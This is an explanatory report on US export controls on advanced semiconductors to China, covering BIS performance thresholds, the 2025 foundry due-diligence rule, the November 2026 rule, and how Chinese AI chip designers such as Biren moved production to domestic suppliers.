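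These 13 entries are marked with footnote 4, which works much like the footnote BIS created for Huawei. It brings in a version of the FDPR with no performance threshold, under which a foundry needs a licence to send chips to the listed company or anyone acting on its behalf. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that this applies to foundries wherever they are.

BIS later said the 2023 listings were partly meant to help foundries avoid breaking the performance limits by accident. The listings did not restrict other companies, including any that a listed designer might recruit to order chips on its behalf, as Huawei appears to have done with Sophgo.

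### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS had concluded that some chips below the 2022 limit were nearly as good for training AI models as those above it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the thresholds to use two measures and dropped the speed of a chip's links as a criterion.

The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Datasheets usually count each of these as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that does 300 teraflops on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers. If the formats give different results, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

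The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. That area includes only dies made with transistors that are not flat, such as finned ones, which means processes of roughly 16nm and finer.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
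| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Without the density test, a designer could split one fast processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and link them in the server. Under the test, a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 stays out of 3A090.a only if its performance is spread over a large enough die. At a TPP of 1,600, the die must be larger than 270 square millimetres. Just under 4,800, it must be larger than about 810 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

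Staying out of both categories is even harder. To do so, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need over 1,500 square millimetres of logic, nearly two full exposure fields. A single-die chip therefore has to stay below 2,400, or 150 teraflops on 16-bit numbers. Each die in Huawei's 910C does about 390 teraflops. The lower category, 3A090.b, is less strict because sellers can use a licence exception if they notify BIS first.

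The Ascend 910B delivers 336 to 386 teraflops, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,400 to 6,200, so TSMC would have needed a licence to make it for any customer in China, whether or not that customer was on the US Entity List.

The 2022 BIS requirement had covered chips going to China itself. The 2023 rule extended it to about 40 other countries and, according to National Law Review (2026), barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.

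Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt from both categories if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. This spared phone, car and gaming chips, but it relied heavily on the designer's word, because a foundry can't tell from a wafer how a customer intends to market the chips.

To help foundries spot false claims, BIS published a warning sign called Red Flag 19. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to investigate and assume that the product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said.

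### The November 2024 stop at 7nm

In November 2024, after the Sophgo affair, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7nm or finer to China. TSMC stopped making such chips for Chinese customers in general, including designers who had never been on the Entity List.

The order applied regardless of a chip's TPP, so even a 7nm AI processor slow enough to pass the 2023 thresholds now needed a licence to go to a Chinese customer. But it bound only one foundry and covered only chips for AI. It did not cover 7nm chips for phones and cars, or any chips made at 16nm or 12nm.

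BIS did not publish the terms as a regulation. The terms may have allowed exceptions, because the January 2025 rule preserves any exemptions that BIS had granted in the previous 12 months from licence requirements it had imposed by individual notice.

### Why BIS turned to counting transistors

In January 2025, BIS gave its own account of why the earlier checks had failed:

- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds, so Red Flag 19 missed some of them.
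- A customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into a product well above it.
- Contracts could prohibit a foundry from examining a customer's design file.
- Even with the file, a foundry could find it hard to work out how fast the chip would be.

BIS wanted criteria that a foundry could check for itself. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can estimate how many transistors a finished package holds if it knows which dies went into it. The foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

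### The presumption of January 2025

The rule covers any logic chip made on a 16/14nm or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company shipping such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed for data centres. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence wherever 3A090.a chips require one. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a shop selling a finished phone does not have to make it.

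There were three ways to overcome it:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorised", and provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a list approved by BIS does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

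The transistor limit rises over time only for packages without HBM, to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text has no figure for 2028, which may be a drafting error.

The foundry approximates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the highest transistor density of the process, then adding up the dies in the package. The result can be much higher than the true number, so a die that passes is safely under the limit. For borderline cases, the foundry can estimate the count from the layout file instead.

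A chip reaches the new rule's limit of 30 billion transistors at a die area of 300 square millimetres if it has 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a typical density for a 7nm-class process. On TSMC's denser N5 process, it reaches the limit at about 220 square millimetres. The Ascend 910B's compute die is about 665 square millimetres, which at the 7nm density gives roughly 66 billion transistors. Under the new rule, TSMC could not have shipped that die to an unlisted Chinese customer by accepting the customer's description of it.

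### Who could be approved or authorised

BIS listed 33 approved designers from the start. Most were large American companies such as Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and a few were from allied countries, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, Sony of Japan and Infineon of Germany. Other companies could apply unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS explained that such companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

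The "authorised" status was for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. Until 13 April 2026 it was open to any designer headquartered in Taiwan or a country that cooperates with the United States on export controls, if the designer was not located in China and had no Chinese parent. The designer had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passed on to BIS every quarter. A questionnaire included questions on whether anyone seemed to be overpaying or had named a freight company as the final destination. After 13 April, a designer also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapsed 180 days after it applied.

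The list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. None had its headquarters in China.

### What the rule left open to Chinese designers

Neither packaging route depended on where the designer was based. A Chinese designer that was not on the Entity List could still have a chip made at 16nm, 7nm or finer if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and was packaged by the foundry or an approved company. Chinese designers could keep ordering phone, television and car chips, but they could no longer ship bare dies from TSMC to a packaging company in China without a licence.

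Huawei's 910C suggests that a chip below the transistor limit could still be an advanced AI chip, which BIS thought "very unlikely". Each die in the 910C has a TPP of about 6,200 and a performance density of about 9.4. If the same design were cut down to 290 square millimetres, it would have about 29 billion transistors and a TPP of about 2,700. It would be under the transistor limit, but both its TPP and its density would exceed the second 3A090.a limit. A real chip of that size would perform somewhat worse, because its memory interfaces and links would take up a larger share of the area, but it could lose much of its performance and still exceed that limit.

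Even if such a chip passed the transistor test, a foundry that knew it was too fast would still have needed a licence. Passing only removed the presumption that the chip was restricted. The November 2024 order may also have barred TSMC from making it, depending on the order's unpublished terms. But the test, which BIS had designed to replace reliance on customers' claims, would not have caught it.

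The packaging routes also allowed HBM with chips below 30 billion transistors. BIS had controlled sales of HBM to China since December 2024, but that control did not apply to memory already packaged with a logic chip whose main function was processing. A Chinese designer could therefore legally obtain HBM as part of a small processor that TSMC had packaged.

The new rule also made front companies harder to use, because a new company with no record could not easily become an approved designer, and foundries had to report on authorised designers. At the same time, in a rule on foundry customers, BIS listed another 16 entities, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

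### Uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

The presumption determined a chip's classification. Whether the foundry then needed a licence depended on the chip's destination. The rule took its destination requirements from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued the same week and which required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear from then on which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid.

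This probably made little difference for a company known to be Chinese, since the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China still applied. It mattered more for a front company in, say, Singapore or Malaysia, because the worldwide requirement would have forced the foundry to seek a licence even if it had not discovered the Chinese owner. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still calling on the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

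BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. This made licences for those chips easier to get but did not change which chips needed one.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule that closed the packaging routes, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, deals mostly with Chinese companies that rent computing time on American chips in data centres abroad. The announcement by BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and does not mention foundries.

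According to National Law Review, a Chinese company could still get advanced computing power before November 2026 by renting it, having chips diverted through a third country, or designing its own chips and having a foreign foundry make them. The new rule restricts all three. For foundries, it amends the note that contains the January 2025 presumption and adds a licence requirement tied to the designer.

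Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which draws on the rule's preamble, designers located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or with an ultimate parent there, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorised. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS also treats the countries in the other two groups as higher risks.

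| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designer from January 2025 | Chinese designer from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | not eligible | not eligible |
| Foundry packages the chip, under 30 billion transistors | open | closed |
| Approved company packages the chip, under 30 billion transistors | open | closed |
| Apply for a licence instead | possible | possible |

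Since Chinese companies can't be approved or authorised, every logic chip they order at 16/14nm or finer now counts as an AI chip for data centres, even if it is a small processor for a television. The transistor count no longer matters. They can get such a chip from TSMC only with a licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the licence requirement for these chips applies worldwide when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. A Chinese designer therefore can't avoid it by having TSMC deliver to a packaging plant in a third country. The requirement restores much of the control on foundries that lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds.

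The rule still leaves an incentive to hide a Chinese parent. According to The Vanguard USA, a designer can use the packaging routes if both it and its ultimate parent are in countries outside the three groups. Singapore and Malaysia are outside the groups, though the rule separately requires licences for advanced AI chips going to either country. A front company there would still have to deceive the foundry about its owner, and its chip would now also have to stay under the transistor limit.

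### Effects on companies outside China

The wider restrictions also affect designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose companies can't qualify as authorised designers and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Timing may also have been a problem for companies in allied countries. Under the January 2025 text, a designer that applied for approval on 13 April 2026 would have lost its authorised status 180 days later, on 10 October, if BIS had not yet decided. Some legitimate designers may therefore have been neither approved nor authorised when the new rule arrived, and would have depended on the transistor count.

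In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported fears that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Foundries had used approved packaging companies as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. The new rule sharply limited this practice to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies. Six of the 24 companies on the 2025 list of approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung.

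### TSMC's response

Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether the shipments complied, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Vanguard USA, citing the same report, noted that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that nobody had said how many shipments it affected or for how long.

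If the report is right, Chinese designers were still getting chips from TSMC at 16nm or finer when the rule took effect, since the rule would not have given TSMC a reason to hold chips made on older processes. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the effects reached "far beyond only chips for data centers" to phone processors, autonomous driving chips and other consumer chips. That fits the rule's text, which has no exception based on a chip's purpose once the packaging routes are unavailable.

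Tom's Hardware presented the presumption about 16nm and 14nm chips as new, although foundries had been subject to it since January 2025. It also reported that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM would no longer clear a chip. That is correct for Chinese designers, but for designers elsewhere it may be a misreading that stems from the January 2025 text. Read literally, one paragraph of that text requires foundries to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are restricted. BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant chips with more than 30 billion.

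The presumption does not cover flat-transistor processes such as 28nm and 40nm, so Chinese designers who are not on the Entity List can still use them without a licence. However, few AI processors made on them would be competitive. To use a finer process, a designer now has to either persuade BIS to grant a licence or find a foundry in China.

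## How did the other designers redesign their chips, and what did it cost them?

Huawei could spread the cost of redesigning its chips over sales of phones and network equipment, but China's smaller designers of AI processors had little else to sell. They could lower a chip's rated performance to stay with TSMC, move to a Chinese foundry, or sell their existing stock and cut spending. Samsung was not an alternative, because the same US rules covered it. The best-documented case is Biren, the Shanghai start-up that TSMC dropped in October 2022.

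### The chips Biren designed for TSMC

Biren started in 2019. Its founders included Zhang Wen, a former president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who had worked at Qualcomm and Huawei, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. In 2022 the company unveiled the BR100, which it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. The chip had more than 77 billion transistors, and TSMC made it on its 7nm process and used its CoWoS packaging, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

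SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* describes how Biren built two products from one die. The BR104 had a single die and the BR100 had two. Each die could do 1,024 trillion operations a second (TOPS) on 8-bit integers. It had three kinds of connection:

- a link to a second die in the same package, at 896 gigabytes a second (GB/s)
- Biren's own BLink connections to other processors, at 256 GB/s
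- a CXL connection, an industry standard for attaching processors to a server, at 128 GB/s

One Nvidia employee told SemiAnalysis that Biren was a bigger threat to Nvidia in AI training than Intel or AMD. The employee was judging the design, since Biren had not yet sold chips in quantity. SemiAnalysis thought no Chinese plant could make such an advanced AI chip at the time, although several Chinese companies could do similar packaging.

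### Seven links instead of eight

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached both 600 TOPS on 8-bit integers and 600 GB/s of data exchange with other chips. The BR100's 2,048 TOPS was more than three times the first limit, so Biren reduced the chip's data exchange rate. Its eight BLinks carried 512 GB/s and CXL another 128, for a total of 640. Biren cut the number of BLinks to seven, which lowered the total to 576.

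Disabling a link was Biren's cheapest option because it required no new layout or masks. It was also hard to police for the same reason, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that the US government could not check whether the eighth link was really disabled. Biren could adjust the chip's stated arithmetic speed just as easily, because its figures assumed a 1 GHz clock.

The cut also brought the BR100 under the limit only if connections were counted for the finished package, and the rule did not say whether to count them by package or by die. Each die had 1,280 GB/s, more than twice the limit, when its link to the neighbouring die was included.

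The BR104 raised the same problem. Its package exchanged only 384 GB/s with other chips, so it met the export rules without change. But its die still contained the fast link for connecting to a second die, though Biren had left that link inactive. SemiAnalysis argued that the BR104 should be restricted too, because Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart and use the dies to build BR100s.

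SemiAnalysis notes that Bloomberg published contradictory reports, each from a single source, on whether TSMC would keep shipping to Biren. In 2022 TSMC stopped, refusing chips that might have been over the limit. The Standard dates the loss of TSMC to October 2023, when BIS put Biren on the Entity List. The two dates are compatible because the listing ruled out slower chips as well.

Even if TSMC had accepted the seven-link chip, Biren would have gained only about a year, because the October 2023 rule removed link speed as a criterion. If Biren counts operations as most datasheets do, one BR104 die has a total processing performance of about 8,200, well above the rule's limit of 4,800. Biren would have had to cut the die's speed by about two fifths to comply.

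### BR106 and BR166

Biren now sells two main processors, the BR106 and the BR166. The broker report *壁仞科技 (06082)* (2026) says the BR166 joins two BR106 dies and has twice the BR106's computing and memory performance. The link between the dies runs at 896 GB/s, the same as in the BR100.

| Chip | Dies | Peak speed, 8-bit | Link between dies | BLink to other processors | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
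| BR104 | 1 | 1,024 TOPS | inactive | 256 GB/s | TSMC, N7 |
| BR100 | 2 | 2,048 TOPS | 896 GB/s | 512 GB/s, later 448 | TSMC, N7 |
| BR106 | 1 | – | – | – | now Chinese suppliers, unnamed |
| BR166 | 2 | twice the BR106 | 896 GB/s | – | now Chinese suppliers, unnamed |

Biren probably first designed the BR106 for production at TSMC. It says that it took about three years to turn the chip's design into a commercial product, and that its products launched commercially in August 2022. TSMC was still taking Biren's orders then. If Chinese suppliers now make the BR106, Biren must have redone the physical design and kept the name, as HiSilicon may have done with the Ascend 910B.

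Biren had an easier starting point than HiSilicon. TSMC made Biren's BR100 on N7, which is about as dense as SMIC's N+1. N7 also does not use EUV, unlike HiSilicon's N7+ and N5. Moving from N7 to SMIC's 7nm-class processes would enlarge a die by perhaps a tenth, compared with about half for a move from N5 to N+2. Biren does not name its foundry, but SMIC is the obvious candidate.

In December 2025 Biren told investors that it had found Chinese suppliers, or developed its own replacements, for everything it had bought that US rules might cover. It said the change had not materially hurt its products' performance, its research or its sales. Biren was selling shares at the time, and "materially" allows for some loss. The claim is more believable for a chip moved from TSMC's N7 process than for one moved from N5.

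Biren's US lawyers had concluded that, until 29 September 2025, the Entity List restrictions applied only to the companies in its group that BIS had listed by name. The unlisted companies could therefore have bought goods under US export controls that the listed ones could not. Biren said that they had not done so and had no plans to.

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Biren said again in November 2026 that it had replaced the components and services in question. Citing the 21st Century Business Herald, it adds that Biren now buys chip manufacturing and packaging from Chinese suppliers.

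### When Biren's Chinese-made chips arrived

Biren has not given a date for its first chip from a Chinese foundry, but its purchases suggest 2025. It bought goods and services worth about 510 million yuan in 2023 and again in 2024, then about 880 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Its largest supplier, which it does not name, received 308 million yuan of the 2025 total. Inventories grew by 448 million yuan in the same six months.

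Biren's revenue then rose from 59 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to about 976 million in the second, for a total of 1,035 million. According to Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company completed volume production of the BR106 and BR166 in every form that year, including cards and server modules, and began supplying clusters of thousands of cards.

By this estimate, the gap between losing TSMC and selling Chinese-made chips in quantity would be two to just over three years, similar to Huawei's almost three years. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Biren attributes the higher spending to advance payments for raw materials, which may have included memory as well as wafers. A small Chinese-made batch could have come earlier.

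Biren sold its first computing products in 2023, after TSMC had stopped making its chips, and earned about 400 million yuan across 2023 and 2024. TSMC may have made some of these chips before it stopped. Biren could still use goods it had received before its Entity Listing, but it could not buy more of them.

### What the change cost Biren

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
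|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.5 | 62 | 337 | 59 |
| Research and development | 1,018 | 886 | 827 | 572 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,038 | 1,051 | 767 | 552 |
| New money from investors | 280 | 50 | 0 | 2,397 |
| Gross margin | – | 76% | 53% | 32% |

Biren's adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs, and changes in the book value of investors' rights to sell back their shares. These items were large and raised its reported loss for the first half of 2025 to 1,601 million yuan, but they did not reflect the cost of designing chips.

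Biren would have made most of these losses even if it had kept TSMC, since young chip designers lose money. Its research spending fell by 19% between 2022 and 2024, so if it redesigned its chips in those years, it did so in place of other work.

The redesign appears to have delayed Biren's next generation of chips. Biren introduced its first chips in 2022, and in December 2025 it was still working towards the tape-out of their successor, the BR20X. Nvidia went from the H100 to Blackwell in roughly the same period. Biren might have been slow with TSMC too, but a start-up that has to lay out the same chip twice has fewer engineers for the next one.

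Biren's payments for outside engineering loosely fit this account. Biren says its prepayments for outside engineering and its licence fees for IP blocks fell in 2023. Its prepayments for engineering and raw materials rose in 2024. Porting a chip to a Chinese foundry would produce that pattern, but so would early work on the BR20X.

Small designers found a redesign harder to afford. Biren's 2023 revenue, about $9 million, would not have paid for one set of masks for an advanced process, while Huawei could spread the price of a set over hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. A small designer also finds it harder to recover from a failed first version.

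Biren also struggled to raise money. Investors put in 280 million yuan in 2022, 50 million in 2023 and nothing in 2024. Biren says no investor withdrew and no customer left because of the Entity Listing, which may be true, but new investment did not resume until 2025, when the company raised 2.4 billion yuan in six months. The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that its listing then raised HK$5.58 billion and that institutions asked for nearly 26 times the shares on offer.

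Biren attributes its falling gross margin to selling more of the BR106C, an entry-level product, in the first half of 2025. Higher costs for Chinese-made wafers could also explain the fall, but the margin alone can't show whether they do, because a single order can change it a lot on sales of 59 million yuan.

### The other designers

The Entity List had shut Cambricon and Moore Threads out of TSMC by late 2023, while the others may have kept some access until November 2026.

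*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-controlled Global Times, gives the latest sales figures for several of these designers. The table also includes the companies' public statements about their suppliers that month.

| Designer | Lost access to TSMC | Statement on manufacturing | Latest sales figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | October 2022 | buys manufacturing and packaging in China | 1.03 billion yuan in 2025 |
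| Cambricon | December 2022 at the latest | – | 5% of China's data-centre AI chips, first half of 2026 |
| Moore Threads | October 2023 at the latest | – | 1.55 billion yuan, third quarter of 2026 |
| MetaX | November 2026 at the latest | improving compatibility with local suppliers | 1.5 billion yuan, third quarter of 2026 |
| Kunlunxin | November 2026 at the latest | – | 4% of China's data-centre AI chips, first half of 2026 |
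| Enflame | November 2026 at the latest | developing cloud chips with Chinese partners | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | November 2026 at the latest | works with several Chinese partners | – |

The dates concern AI processors made at 16nm or finer without a US licence.

### Moore Threads and MetaX

Zhang Jianzhong, a former head of Nvidia's China business, founded Moore Threads. The company lost 5 billion yuan in the three years before it applied to list in Shanghai, according to Chen's *Moore Threads files for IPO*. Its revenue over those three years totaled less than the 702 million yuan it took in during the first half of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first domestic GPU stock is here!* (2025). It therefore lost at least 7 yuan for every yuan of sales over the three years.

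The Shanghai exchange nevertheless cleared the listing in under three months, and Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) says the company aimed to raise 8 billion yuan. Access to this kind of money is a major reason designers on the Entity List could afford to continue.

Moore Threads reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,774% higher than a year earlier. The increase is so large partly because the earlier quarter was weak. The reported rate implies revenue of only about 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025, down from an average of 351 million a quarter in the first half of that year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a little over four times that average. That is still fast growth, but the company's sales evidently depend on when a few large orders arrive.

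Moore Threads' gross margin in the first half of 2025 was 71%, while Biren's was 32%. If Chinese foundries had sharply raised costs for everyone, both margins should have been low. But Moore Threads may have been selling older stock or more expensive products, so the comparison is weak evidence about wafer prices.

MetaX's third-quarter revenue rose 367% to 1.5 billion yuan, which implies about 320 million a year earlier. On 16 November 2026, the day BIS issued its new rule, the company told investors that it was strengthening its compatibility with the local supply chain. Because it described this as work in progress, MetaX may not yet have moved all its production to China, though the phrase could also refer to servers and software.

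### Cambricon and Kunlunxin

Judging by market share, Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, and Kunlunxin, the chip company of the search firm Baidu, shipped roughly 80,000. The market research firm IDC, whose figures Zhang takes from Reuters, put Nvidia's shipments to China at 678,000, or 34% of the market, and Huawei's at 572,000, or 28%. Both figures imply a total of about 2 million, of which Cambricon had 5% and Kunlunxin 4%.

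BIS listed Cambricon in December 2022, and stock bought before then is unlikely to have supplied the 100,000 processors it shipped in six months of 2026. Cambricon therefore probably had a manufacturer after its listing. A Chinese foundry is much more likely than a foreign one, which would have needed a US licence, but the shipment figure doesn't show which one it was.

Kunlunxin's count is harder to interpret, because its chips could have come from a foreign foundry, a Chinese one or both. IDC also counts a small chip for running models the same as a large one for training them.

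### Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX

After the November 2026 rule, two more designers issued statements to reassure customers. Enflame said it had a healthy order backlog and was working with several Chinese companies to develop AI chips for cloud computing on a domestic supply chain. Iluvatar CoreX said its production was normal and that close partnerships with several Chinese suppliers had made its supply more stable.

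Enflame and Iluvatar claim less than Biren, which says it has already replaced its foreign suppliers. Enflame describes chips still in development, and Iluvatar does not say that its chips are made in China. Neither names a foundry. Both had good reasons to be vague, since if they named one, US officials would know where to look and rivals would know whose capacity to bid for.

Other uses of the word "domestic" need similar care. In July 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon launched a cluster of 100,000 AI cards that it called fully domestic. Zhang describes the cluster's chips as Chinese-designed, but that description does not identify the manufacturer.

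### What the 2026 results say about the chips

Revenue rose at every designer for which Zhang's article gives a third-quarter figure, but the quarter ended in September, before the new rule closed the remaining legal route to TSMC. The results of designers not on the Entity List may include sales of chips made by TSMC, so they are not evidence of how well a redesign for a Chinese foundry worked.

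The designers also gained customers for reasons unrelated to quality. Nvidia shipped 44% fewer processors to China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of more than 500,000. Customers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips bought what was available, so strong sales don't show that the designers' chips are fast. Independent tests that ran the TSMC-made and Chinese-made versions of a designer's chip on the same AI model, and measured the power each used, would be better evidence.

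Shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell in response to the November rule. On 25 November, the first three reached their lowest prices since listing, then recovered slightly the next day. Biren's shares fell even though the company says it no longer relies on foreign manufacturers. Investors may have doubted that claim, sold shares across the whole sector, or expected designers shut out of TSMC to compete with Biren for the same Chinese factories. An industry analyst told Yicai Global that even designers with enough orders may have to reconsider when, and on what scale, they can secure manufacturing capacity.

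## Which licensed design blocks and software tools were lost, and what replaced them?

To use a Chinese foundry, a designer needs circuits and software to lay out a chip for it. Before 2020, Chinese designers bought much of this abroad. US rules cut off some of it for everyone in China and much more for companies on the Entity List. Other parts became useless once TSMC stopped taking the designers' orders.

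| What designers used | Main suppliers | What cut it off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's instruction set and phone cores | Arm | Arm's own decision of May 2019 | Arm reversed it; Huawei later moved to its own cores |
| Arm's fastest server cores | Arm | export controls on the technology | lost, at least to Alibaba |
| Cells, memory and interfaces for TSMC's processes | TSMC, IP vendors | the loss of TSMC | Huawei has new versions at SMIC; less is known about other firms |
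| Design software, listed companies | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | the 2020 rules for Huawei, Entity Listings for others | no legal supply without a licence; replacement only partly proven |
| Design software, other Chinese companies | the same three | US letters of May 2025 | restored in July 2025, except tools for the next transistor type |
| Packaging of AI processors with HBM | TSMC | the same rules as for the dies | Chinese packaging companies |

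### Processor cores

Arm's customers can build a chip around its ready-made cores. They can also license only its instruction set, the basic commands software uses to control a processor, and design their own cores.

Arm reportedly suspended its business with Huawei in May 2019, soon after the Entity Listing. An internal memo said that Arm's designs contained "US origin technology", according to TechNode (2019). Arm is British but has engineers in Austin, Texas. That October, Arm announced that it had reviewed its Armv8-A architecture and the successor, found both to be of non-US origin, and could support HiSilicon on both, according to The Register's *We can go our own Huawei!* (2019). Arm's Chinese joint venture had claimed a month earlier that supplies never stopped. That may be true, since The Register describes the May decision as a plan to end the relationship in November.

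According to Counterpoint Research, Huawei already held a perpetual licence for the Armv8 architecture, so it had less to lose than headlines implied. It was unclear whether Huawei could also license the newer Armv9. Caixin's *Arm Says Its Latest Chip Architecture Could Be Made Available to Huawei* (2021) quotes Arm vice president Ian Smythe as saying that US intellectual property made up less than 25% of Armv9, so US export rules did not apply to it.

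That reason applies only to the content test. In August 2020 BIS had extended the FDPR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of listed US software, and chip designers nearly everywhere use US software. This rule matters more for a finished core than for an instruction set, which is closer to a specification. Arm said it had informed the US authorities, which does not mean they agreed.

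In practice Huawei got both the Armv9 instruction set, which it used for its own large cores in the Kirin 9000S, and Arm's A510 core design, which it used for the small ones. According to Patel and colleagues, US rules did not prevent this because Arm does not directly control its Chinese joint venture, and because Arm's engineers developed the instruction set in Cambridge and the A510 in Cambridge and Sophia, France.

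Huawei has since replaced the small cores too. Ahmad and Wagner identify all the processor cores in the Kirin 9020 and 9030 as part of Huawei's own TaiShan family. In performance per clock cycle, they rate the 9030's largest core level with Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design, the middle one near the Cortex-A720 and the smallest near the Cortex-A520. The chips are slower than these comparisons imply because Huawei runs the cores at much lower clock speeds. This is the best-documented replacement because independent testers measured the cores in phones on sale.

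Alibaba could not license Arm's Neoverse V1 server core, according to TechPowerUp's *Export Regulations Hinder China's Plans for Custom Arm-Based Processors*, which cites the Financial Times. The obstacle was the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. These controls depend on what the technology can do, so they applied even though Alibaba was not on the Entity List.

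Huawei designs its own graphics cores, called Maleoon. The version in the Kirin 9030 is the first with hardware for ray tracing, a method of simulating light. It matches the Apple A16 in ray-tracing tests, though current flagship chips are up to 3.7 times as fast. It is unclear from public evidence how much of Moore Threads' graphics hardware is licensed, so the effect of the Entity Listing on that hardware is unknown.

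The arithmetic engines matter most for AI work, and Chinese designers largely developed their own. Patel and colleagues note that Biren employed many designers from Nvidia's Shanghai office and that its architecture closely resembles Nvidia's. They also say that MetaX made its chips compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Export rules on licensed cores do little to stop engineers from taking their know-how to a new employer.

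### Circuits tied to one process

The standard cells, memory blocks and analogue interface circuits that HiSilicon used at TSMC became useless for any chip it wanted SMIC to make, without a regulator having to ban them. HiSilicon had to build or buy replacements.

The Kirin chips show that Huawei has replacement cell libraries. Its logic cells are shorter on SMIC's N+3 process than on N+2, so someone drew and measured a full library for each. Ahmad and Wagner think the Kirin 9030 has only one type of cell because of SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software.

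The on-chip memory is better than one might expect. Next to the graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found an eight-transistor cell of 0.0463 square micrometres, with a separate read port so that reading does not disturb the stored bit. They did not find the ordinary dense six-transistor cell in a cross-section, but they estimate its area at 0.0260 square micrometres from the eight-transistor cell's dimensions. That would make it about the size of the cells on Samsung's 7nm and 5nm processes.

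A memory block also needs circuits to read and write its cells. The largest cache in the Kirin 9030 reaches 66% of the density that the estimated cell size would allow. Huawei also changed the makeup of each bank in its shared processor cache, from 16 blocks of 128 KiB and 16 of 32 KiB in the Kirin 9020 to 48 identical 64 KiB blocks in the 9030. A designer limited to a few fixed layouts could not easily do that, so Huawei or a supplier probably has a memory compiler that works for N+3.

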